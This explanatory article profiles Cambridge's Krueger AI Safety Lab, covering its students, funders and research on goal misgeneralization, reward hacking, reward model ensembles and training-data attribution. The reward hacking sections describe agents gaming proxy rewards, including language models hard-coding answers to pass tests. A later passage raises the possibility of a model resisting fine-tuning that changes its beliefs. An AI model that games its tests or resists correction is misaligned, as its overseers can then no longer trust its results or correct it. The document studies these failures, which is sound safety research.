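# Students, affiliates and alumni of the Krueger AI Safety Lab

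## The lab and the people who worked in it, 2021 to 2024

The Krueger AI Safety Lab (KASL) was David Krueger's research group at the University of Cambridge from 2021 to 2024. Its members studied how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm (AI safety), and especially how to build systems that do what their designers or users intend (AI alignment). The group was small. Krueger supervised or co-supervised at least seven doctoral students at Cambridge, and a few visitors and interns worked alongside them.

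KASL was part of the Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBL), a machine learning and neuroscience laboratory in the University of Cambridge's engineering department, where Krueger was an assistant professor. The university's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023) describes him as leading a CBL research group on deep learning, alignment and safety. He was also a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival. His CBL profile gives his broad aim as reducing the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI systems. It also lists narrower interests, which are a fair guide to what his students went on to study: how systems exploit the scores they train on, how to align large general-purpose models, and how deep learning generalizes from its training data to new cases.

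According to his CV, Krueger held his Cambridge appointment from June 2021 to September 2024 and has held his post at the Université de Montréal since November 2024. IVADO, a Montréal consortium for AI research, also lists him as an assistant professor at the university since 2024, and *David Krueger*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funds his chair, lists Cambridge as an earlier post. He returned with the move to Mila, the Montréal AI institute where he had done his graduate work. In 2023, during his Cambridge appointment, he was a research director on the founding team of the British government's AI Security Institute.

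### The machine learning behind the research

Neural networks are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Deep learning trains them by repeatedly making small changes to those values until the network does better on its examples. A trained network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Researchers can record these to get some view of what happens inside a system that nobody wrote line by line.

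A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of data to give it new facts, a particular manner or a particular skill.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. After each action, its situation changes and it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. What the designers wanted affects this sum only through the rewards they chose.

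Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the two methods. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward for fine-tuning the first.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters later, such as snow for a driving system trained on dry roads. Good results in training are not enough to predict how the system will behave after the shift, and a good deal of the group's research was about this problem.

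### Students, visitors and affiliates

Four of the doctoral students listed Krueger as their only supervisor. Lauro Langosco had studied mathematics at ETH Zurich and interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley. He was mainly interested in alignment, and also in how deep learning systems generalize and scale. Usman Anwar wanted to find ways for people to convey rich preferences to AI agents, including preferences that change over time. Both men are listed among eleven fellows in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*, published by Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. It set aside about $1,840,000 over five years for the eleven.

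The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paid for half of Anwar's fellowship. The institute's page *Usman Anwar* lists his topics as inverse constrained reinforcement learning, impact regularizers and generalization. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning means inferring the limits someone is observing from their behaviour. An impact regularizer is a penalty that discourages an agent from causing large side effects.

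Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui joined the lab after a master's degree at TU Kaiserslautern and an internship at NVIDIA's research arm. The Computational and Biological Learning Lab's profile of him, from his first year, gives his main interest as the "empirical theory" of deep learning, which uses experiments to find out how the models work. His alignment research at that point was on robustness, which the profile calls a "myopic" problem.

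Stephen Chung had studied at the University of Massachusetts Amherst under Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and looked for biologically plausible alternatives to the standard algorithm for training neural networks. Chung explained in *Stephen Chung* that the project at Cambridge was to let agents learn how to plan for the situation at hand. Earlier agents followed a planning procedure written by a programmer.

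Three more students each had a second Cambridge supervisor alongside Krueger. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, who had a master's degree in AI from the University of Amsterdam, had worked with CHAI and spent a year on robotics at Sony AI in Zurich. He says he works with Krueger and Richard Turner, a machine learning professor. Bruno Mlodozeniec, a Cambridge engineering graduate, started under the same two supervisors in January 2023 on a joint doctoral fellowship between Cambridge and Tübingen. Mlodozeniec's profile at the Computational and Biological Learning Lab describes an interest in how a network learns the structure of its data and whether that helps it handle unfamiliar inputs. Nitarshan Rajkumar's other supervisor was Ferenc Huszár. Rajkumar mentions a scholarship from Twitter, a master's degree at Mila and an interest in policy for advanced AI.

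Alan Chan, a doctoral student at Mila, visited Cambridge on a grant of $12,321 made in October 2022. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's grant summary, *Alan Chan*, the money paid for a four-month stay to test language models and RLHF systems for non-myopia, the tendency to give up short-term gains for long-term ones. The worry was that a future system with that trait might carry out long deceptive plans. The summary identifies Chan's hosts only as "academics in Cambridge". *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a 2023 paper, links him more clearly to Krueger's group, since he is the first of its twenty authors and Langosco, Krasheninnikov and Krueger are among the others.

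Karim Abdel Sadek, Joschka Braun and Fazl Barez had looser ties, as interns or affiliates. Egor Krasheninnikov's status is less clear. He and Dmitrii contributed equally to a 2024 paper, with Mlodozeniec and Krueger as co-authors, on how language models come to trust some sources more than others. He was a close collaborator on one of the group's main projects, but that does not show that he held a post or a student place there, since many people who never belonged to the lab have written papers with Krueger.

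### Who paid for the lab, and why

In February 2021, before Krueger took up the post, the Long-Term Future Fund awarded him $200,000 for computing resources and salaries. The fund is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers and a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained the award in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, which remains the fullest case anyone has made for the lab.

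Gleave thought CHAI was then the only university group with a critical mass of technical safety researchers, so students who cared about safety tended to end up in labs that worked on something else. He had himself advised applicants to put the quality of a programme ahead of the freedom to choose an important topic. A safety lab at a strong university would spare them that choice. He also estimated that its graduates would save six months to a year of reading and clarifying their own thinking.

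The biggest possible benefit, and one of the least certain, was eventually reaching AI researchers outside effective altruism. Much of the safety field had come through that movement, and Gleave saw a far larger pool of talent beyond it. A professor at Cambridge could recruit some of these researchers as students and perhaps shift the views of senior colleagues.

The students' backgrounds fit both hopes to some degree. Langosco and Krasheninnikov had already been at CHAI, so the lab gave them a place to pursue an existing interest in safety. Siddiqui and Chung came from mainstream machine learning and seem more like the recruits Gleave had in mind, although a short profile page is weak evidence of when someone became interested in safety.

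The grant also addressed shortages of student funding and computing power. Krueger had received his job offer after many funding deadlines had passed, which shut that year's applicants out of most scholarships, and international students in Britain had few to begin with. CBL had around two GPUs (the chips used to train neural networks) per student, spread across many small machines, and a student there told Gleave that this limited experiments and wasted time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger*, a later summary by the same grantmaking team, says Krueger's own group had fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them state of the art. Gleave's original figure was for CBL as a whole, so the summary is the only source for the more specific claim about KASL. The summary also reduces the case for the grant to the prospect of a "steady pipeline of new safety researchers".

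Gleave also had doubts about the grant. The money came without restrictions, so Krueger might spend it on a student whom the fund would have turned down. He accepted this because Krueger had a strong incentive to choose well and needed to make offers quickly. Gleave would have been more excited by a new lab at Stanford or MIT. He also thought a shortage of mentors might soon stop limiting the field, since more senior safety researchers were graduating and looking for faculty jobs. In that case the lab would matter much less than he hoped. Based on the lab's short-term effects alone, he thought the grant "(barely)" deserved funding.

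A much larger grant followed within months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,000,000 in general support for Krueger's group from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund had expected such a grant and arranged to get back the first $120,000 of it. On those terms, the group would have kept $880,000 of Tallinn's grant, and $1,080,000 from the two funders together.

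Open Philanthropy recommended another $250,000 over four years for Krueger's machine learning research. In April 2022 he also received part of a larger round of funding for alignment projects. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists him in the group working on truthful and honest AI. Open Philanthropy gives the total for all recipients as $14,459,002.

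Some grants went directly to students. Anwar received £5,000 from Open Philanthropy for research with Krueger. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Dmitrii Krasheninnikov $85,530 to make him more productive during his doctorate (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). Gleave, who also wrote that entry, expected a doctorate to go better when student and supervisor share interests, and he thought Krasheninnikov and his supervisor did. For the general reasoning, he referred to his earlier report, which estimated that an extra $20,000 a year might free two to eight hours of work a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. He would gladly pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, would still lean towards paying $100, and would lean against $200. Spread over four years, Krasheninnikov's grant comes to about $21,000 a year, close to the sum in that example.

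The people behind these decisions overlapped a good deal. Oliver Habryka helped run the Long-Term Future Fund and was also one of the six recommenders in the round that produced Tallinn's million. Asya Bergal chaired the fund while working for Open Philanthropy. Gleave was an Open Philanthropy fellow in the same 2022 class as Langosco and Anwar. Grants from several funders are therefore weaker evidence of independent approval than they seem. Tallinn's round also used a procedure that, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes.

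### The move to Montréal

Krueger left while several of his students were still working on their doctorates, and they kept working with him after the move. Krasheninnikov's homepage, which lists papers from 2025, still described him as a Cambridge doctoral student working with Krueger and Turner, and one of those papers is by the three of them. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists that paper among Krueger's publications, along with one by Mlodozeniec and Turner and another by Siddiqui and co-authors.

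Supervision after Krueger left was probably easiest to arrange for Krasheninnikov and Mlodozeniec, since Turner already supervised them at Cambridge. Langosco, Anwar, Siddiqui and Chung had listed only Krueger, so their only named supervisor would be overseas unless Cambridge found them another. Joint papers show that people kept working together, but they are poor evidence of who formally supervised the students or met with them each week.

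Krueger kept a formal link to Cambridge through his affiliation with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He was a full-time professor in Montréal for only a short time before he went on leave for 2026, and he was not accepting new students.

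## Agents that learn the wrong goal, and rewards that mislead

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills after a distribution shift but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. An agent may also become incompetent after a shift, and get stuck or wander about. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization could be more dangerous, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes.

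The project started outside KASL, when a programme called the AI Safety Camp brought the team together. Krueger joined after the first preprint and proposed the formal definition and one of the maze experiments. The final version appeared in 2022 at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The main experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen. It starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. A program generates so many levels that the agent can't rely on memorized routes. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

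The reward was correct throughout, but in training "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and increasing that percentage helped further.

Some coins lie in the agent's path, so the researchers also calculated how often a policy that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. Even an agent trained with no misplaced coins did only slightly better than that, though this may not mean much. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and skill at avoiding lava and monsters could explain the difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, also reproduced the failure and found that spreading the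 training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere.

In a maze game, a mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the team put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The team then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and made that region larger. The agent improved as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

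In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed in a random position. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek the colour or the shape, since its training was consistent with both.

The last game had keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

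### Does a network have a goal?

Saying that a network has a particular goal is open to fair objection, because a network is only a large set of numbers and several goals could fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent got there, it ran through the wall and kept going right.

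The agent in the same test had two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that predicts how much reward is still to come. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though the actor learns from the critic's predictions. This suggests that a correct critic would not guarantee a correct actor.

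Their more general answer was to define a goal through behaviour. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did, and compare two explanations of it. One treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward R:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards.

Here η(R) is how plausible each reward was before anyone looked at the behaviour. The other explanation treats the policy as a device following some fixed rule d:

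p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules.

Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the policy earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device. Under this definition, a policy has a goal if a goal predicts its behaviour better than a fixed rule does.

This worked as hoped in a small grid world. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it kept walking to where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for a policy that had memorized a route and acted randomly when it started elsewhere. But it is hard to choose sensible values for η, and the sums soon become too large to compute. For CoinRun and the mazes, the only evidence is still the agent's visible behavior.

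More recent work makes the word "goal" easier to defend. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a particular shape and colour, then put each agent in mazes with two objects. They gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-back pairs, even though training did not require such consistent preferences.

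Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result, so neither result looks like a general rule. Brown and Young also found that goals learned in a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

### Training where the agent does worst

One remedy is to vary the training levels more, but designers may not know which variations matter because they do not know what wrong goal the agent is learning. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Anwar and Krueger, looked for a way to find the useful levels automatically.

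They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce the true reward. A maze with the cheese outside its usual corner is usually distinguishing, but one with the cheese in that corner is not. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. If 1% of those levels are distinguishing and the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average.

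Real training stops a little short of the best possible policy. If it tolerates a shortfall ε of 0.01 or more, the corner-seeking mouse counts as near-optimal. More generally, the paper's first theorem shows that if the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, some policy is near-optimal in training but still pursues the wrong goal afterwards. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on what networks learn easily.

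The alternative uses regret, the gap between the best achievable result in a level θ and what the current policy π gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

An adversary, another part of the training program, picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary supplies more mazes with the cheese away from the corner, until ignoring the cheese is no longer a good strategy. The aim is to minimize the maximum regret, hence "minimax".

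This comes with a guarantee because the policy observes which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level. Any policy within ε of that ideal loses at most ε in each level and in any later mix of the same levels. The guarantee does not cover levels that the adversary could never have chosen.

The team rebuilt the cheese and key games as grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. To learn the right goal, ordinary training needed about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In the game with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%.

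The simpler of these methods stores high-regret levels and replays them. ACCEL, which is more flexible, also makes small edits to the stored levels. With regret calculated exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

Exact regret can rarely be calculated because it requires knowing the best possible result in a level. The practical estimate instead uses the agent's best result so far in that level. In the keys-and-chests game, this estimate was poor because the agent seldom did well in the distinguishing levels by luck, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. An adversary that only replays levels also cannot use distinguishing levels if none turn up. When ACCEL's edits could create such levels, it succeeded even if there were none at the start.

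The largest assumption is that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels the adversary finds, which are the cases a designer is most likely to have overlooked.

### When a proxy reward can mislead

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which scored badly on a correct reward, an agent that hacks its reward scores well on a flawed one. Designers often train agents on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what they want. An agent hacks the proxy when it scores higher on it while doing worse on the true reward. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the course. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a newer example, in which language models write hard-coded answers to pass a programmer's tests.

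Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Krueger were co-authors. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ increases one reward and decreases the other. If this is not true of any two policies, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

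Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1, so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. It ignores the kitchen, but skipping the kitchen loses the owner no more than cleaning another counted room gains.

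A small change in the rooms' true values can make a safe proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, which is worth more than the other two rooms combined.

Skalse and colleagues showed that if the agent may choose among all stochastic policies, which can pick actions with any probabilities, only two kinds of reward pair are unhackable, and both are of little interest. Either the two rewards rank all policies identically, or one of them is constant and so gives every policy the same value.

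The reason is that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts. The value is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over every state s and action a, where R is the reward and F counts how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function therefore points in a direction in the space of visit counts. Unless two rewards point the same way, some step in that space raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. An agent that can adjust its probabilities slightly in any direction can always take that step.

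The cleaning robot shows the effect if it can act at random. One policy always cleans only the kitchen. Another cleans only the attic one time in ten and otherwise cleans nothing. The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom gives the attic policy 0.1 and the kitchen policy 0, while the true reward gives the attic policy 0.1 and the kitchen policy 1. Because the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order, a proxy that was safe for all-or-nothing policies is now hackable. The theorem still applies if the agent considers only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

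There are gaps between the policies in a finite set. Gradually rotating the true reward towards one that would reverse the ranking of some pair makes two policies tie before their order flips. Stopping at the first tie gives a reward that differs from the original but doesn't reverse its ranking of any pair.

Skalse and colleagues stated that this always works if at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a minor correction by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, all the policies tie at the same moment, and the new reward ranks no policy above another. The paper also extends the definition to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. For these agents, a safe and interesting pair is not guaranteed to exist even if the set of policies is finite.

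It is easy to read too much into these theorems, because a pair counts as hackable if hacking could happen at all, even if training never comes near the two policies that prove it. The definition also counts policies that score low on the proxy but have a very good true outcome. Skalse and colleagues give an example of how improbable this is: an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They thought their definition was arguably too strict. They advised using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

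In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues try to measure harm more directly. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reasonable proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This definition is less strict and probably closer to what engineers worry about.

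Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare the outcome of deploying an agent with what would have happened without it. They measure how far the outcome's value falls from that baseline towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. By this measure, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but far too little to count as a catastrophe.

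### Using several reward models

In RLHF, the proxy is the reward model, which predicts people's preferences. A language model that optimizes against it for long enough usually learns to exploit its mistakes. The predicted score keeps rising, but the answers improve for a time and then get worse, which is called overoptimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by training five reward models and being cautious where their scores differed. Krueger was a co-author, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference.

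The simplest way to combine the models is to average their scores. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score instead. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose three models score one answer 4, 4 and 1, and score a second answer 2.5 each time. Plain averaging picks the first answer, which averages 3. Worst-case scoring picks the second, because the first answer's lowest score is 1. The first answer's scores have a variance of 2, and the variance penalty subtracts λ times that from its average. With λ at 0.5, the value the team used for best-of-n sampling, the first answer falls to 2 and ranks below the second, which stays at 2.5. With λ at 0.1, which they used in one of their other tests, it falls only to 2.8 and still ranks first.

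Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers followed earlier work and used a much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges. It labelled the training data for the small reward models and measured the true quality of the results. Human annotators' disagreement rate is often about 25%, so the team also ran a version with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by present standards.

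In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The team went up to 12,500 answers per prompt and saw no overoptimization with either cautious method. Plain averaging did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. Coste and colleagues report an improvement over a single reward model of up to 70% in their abstract, and of up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones in their results.

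Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious methods reduced it but eliminated it only when the team added a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes a single reward model with three separate outputs, which takes less compute to run than five reward models and performed about as well as a full ensemble.

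A more serious weakness is that the five models were nearly identical. They shared the same pretrained network and data, and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the examples. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, tested how much this matters. It used real human preferences for two of its three tasks, and pretrained five networks from scratch so that some ensembles would be more diverse.

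On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen using a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and a more diverse ensemble, with separate pretraining, raised it to 90%. But even the diverse ensembles rewarded some features they shouldn't have. In one task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble scored these features highly, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Their evidence is better than the 2023 Cambridge result for judging how the method would do with real people.

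Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit mathematically. If J judges make errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging the scores of five judges with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6 of a single judge's, and adding more judges can't bring it below half.

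Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement among the judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives long answers 2 points too many, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were 2 points better. A developer can tell these cases apart only with further assumptions about the judges or a check from outside the panel, such as a program that verifies whether an answer is correct.

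## What models take from their training data and how they use it

In addition to learning from rewards, a language model learns claims from a huge number of documents, and some of those claims are false. Its developers usually can't tell which documents led to a particular answer. Several members of the lab studied how training examples change a model and what can be learned about a network from its activations.

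### Reliable and unreliable sources

A Wikipedia article is usually a better guide to other text than a post on an anonymous message board. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a language model can pick up such a difference during fine-tuning and then learn more from the better source. Krueger had a vague idea for the project, and he and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov turned it into an experiment. Dmitrii led the work, Egor Krasheninnikov built most of the software, and Mlodozeniec ran a version with images. The paper appeared at ICML in 2024.

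The team took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Some training examples were questions and answers about an alias, such as one showing that xyz was a queen. Others were definitions that matched an alias to a name, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, so the tags had no meaning for the model beforehand.

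In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, a definition tagged unreliable might match abc to Socrates when the answers described someone who had lived in Britain.

The second stage contained only definitions, with new people and new aliases. The model then answered questions about these people more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and its training error was practically the same for both. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model had learned how to learn through ordinary training alone.

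They describe the differences as small but significant, based on 20 runs with fresh aliases and tags. The gap was wider when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. In that test, however, definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen worked even better than those with the reliable tag, which had a perfect record. The team could not explain this result, and it makes "trust" seem too simple a description.

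Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliably the tags predicted whether definitions agreed with the answers. When the tags had no predictive value, the model treated them alike. At 95% reliability, the model absorbed definitions with the reliable tag that the answers contradicted more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag. A model could therefore learn the mistakes of a source that is nearly always right. The researchers also worried that widespread, consistent support for a conspiracy theory could poison a model in a similar way.

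One proposed explanation is based on the tendency of small-batch training to favour networks in which the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. An example's gradient shows how training would adjust the network's values to do better on that example. After the first stage, the gradients of new definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those of the matching questions, so learning such a definition should also improve the answers. As this explanation predicts, the effect weakened with larger batches and almost disappeared when each step used all the data. But large batches also made the model worse at everything, so this evidence is not decisive.

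Another possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and retrieves mainly the reliable kind. The team tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The probe could not identify which tag had introduced an alias, so the model probably does not look up the tag when it answers.

Implicit meta-learning also appeared in a small model trained from scratch and in an image classifier. Among the Pythia language models used for the main experiment, it became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. It also depended on word order, and appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. Real documents rarely contain such a clear marker of reliability, and the team did not test the kind of data used to train real language models. It is still unclear how much implicit meta-learning affects models in everyday use.

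### Traces of training order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) later used similar aliases in *Fresh in memory* to test whether a model's activations show when it learned something. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on six sets of facts, one after another. They then averaged the activations for the people in each set and projected the averages onto a plane. The six points lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training.

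A probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for people not used to train the probe. In a version with two sets, a model fine-tuned to report which set an alias came from was right 79.8% of the time.

Training again on one set moved its average to the "most recent" end of the line, which suggests that the signal tracks the latest exposure. But after 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, when every set was equally recent, the probe still reached about 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The size of the activations and the model's confidence did not fully explain the signal.

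Krasheninnikov and colleagues were interested in this partly because developers can change what a model treats as true by fine-tuning it on invented documents. A model that could identify what it learned recently might resist such changes. The experiment does not show that any model resists them, and the researchers do not know whether a model can use the signal without extra training.

### Tracing an output back to the data

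The most direct way to find out how a training example affected a model is to remove it and train the model again, but doing this for every example would take far too much computation. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to diffusion models, a common type of image generator. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, then produces new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The paper was an oral presentation at ICLR 2025.

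Suppose training minimizes the average loss over N examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ, xₙ).

Here θ stands for all the network's adjustable values, and ℓ(θ, x) is its error on example x. To remove an example z gradually, subtract a multiple ε of its loss:

L(θ) − ε ℓ(θ, z).

At ε = 0, z has its full weight, and at ε = 1/N it is gone. Write θ(ε) for the values that minimize this expression. The slope at a minimum is zero, so

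∇L(θ(ε)) − ε ∇ℓ(θ(ε), z) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

H θ′(0) − ∇ℓ(z) = 0, and therefore θ′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the loss curves around the minimum. Removing z means increasing ε from 0 to 1/N, so θ changes by about (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z). Any quantity m that depends on θ, such as the loss on a generated image, then changes by about

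(1/N) ∇m · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

A simple check of the formula is to fit a single number to 1, 2, 3 and 6 by least squares, which gives their mean, 3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower the mean by 0.75, but the true drop is 1. The error shrinks as the data grow, and with 1,000 examples the estimate would be 0.1% too small.

The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. Its derivation assumes that training reaches a single best θ, which real training may not do. The formula also requires the inverse of H, which is enormous. One layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H alone has a trillion entries.

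Mlodozeniec and colleagues first replaced H with a generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's output as a linear function of θ. They then simplified this matrix with K-FAC, which handles each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the matrix from two small matrices. For the layer described above, the two small matrices have about two million entries in total.

To test the estimates, the team retrained models on random halves of the data and compared the predicted ranking of the changes with the actual one. Their method beat TRAK, its closest predecessor, in every setting. When estimating changes in the training loss, it also beat a variant of TRAK that other researchers had tuned to this benchmark. The team then removed the 2% or 10% of images that each method rated most influential and retrained. Removing the images their method picked consistently had a larger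 effect.

The numerical predictions were less reliable. The method often predicted that removing a group of images would reduce the loss on a generated image, but removal mostly increased it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also came to doubt whether removing training data always had much effect for their method to predict. In a copyright dispute, a natural question is whether an artist's work made a particular image more likely. But once the training set was large enough, the model's probability of producing a given image hardly changed, whichever random half of the data the researchers removed. Random halves leave many similar images behind, so this does not show what would happen if a developer removed everything by one artist. The researchers recommended their method for exploring a model's behaviour and selecting data, but thought that copyright cases would need more accurate estimates.

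*Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids the Hessian by calculating how training images affect the model's outputs without first estimating the change in its parameters. It also cites evidence that influence functions for deep networks are brittle, with results that depend on the network's settings.

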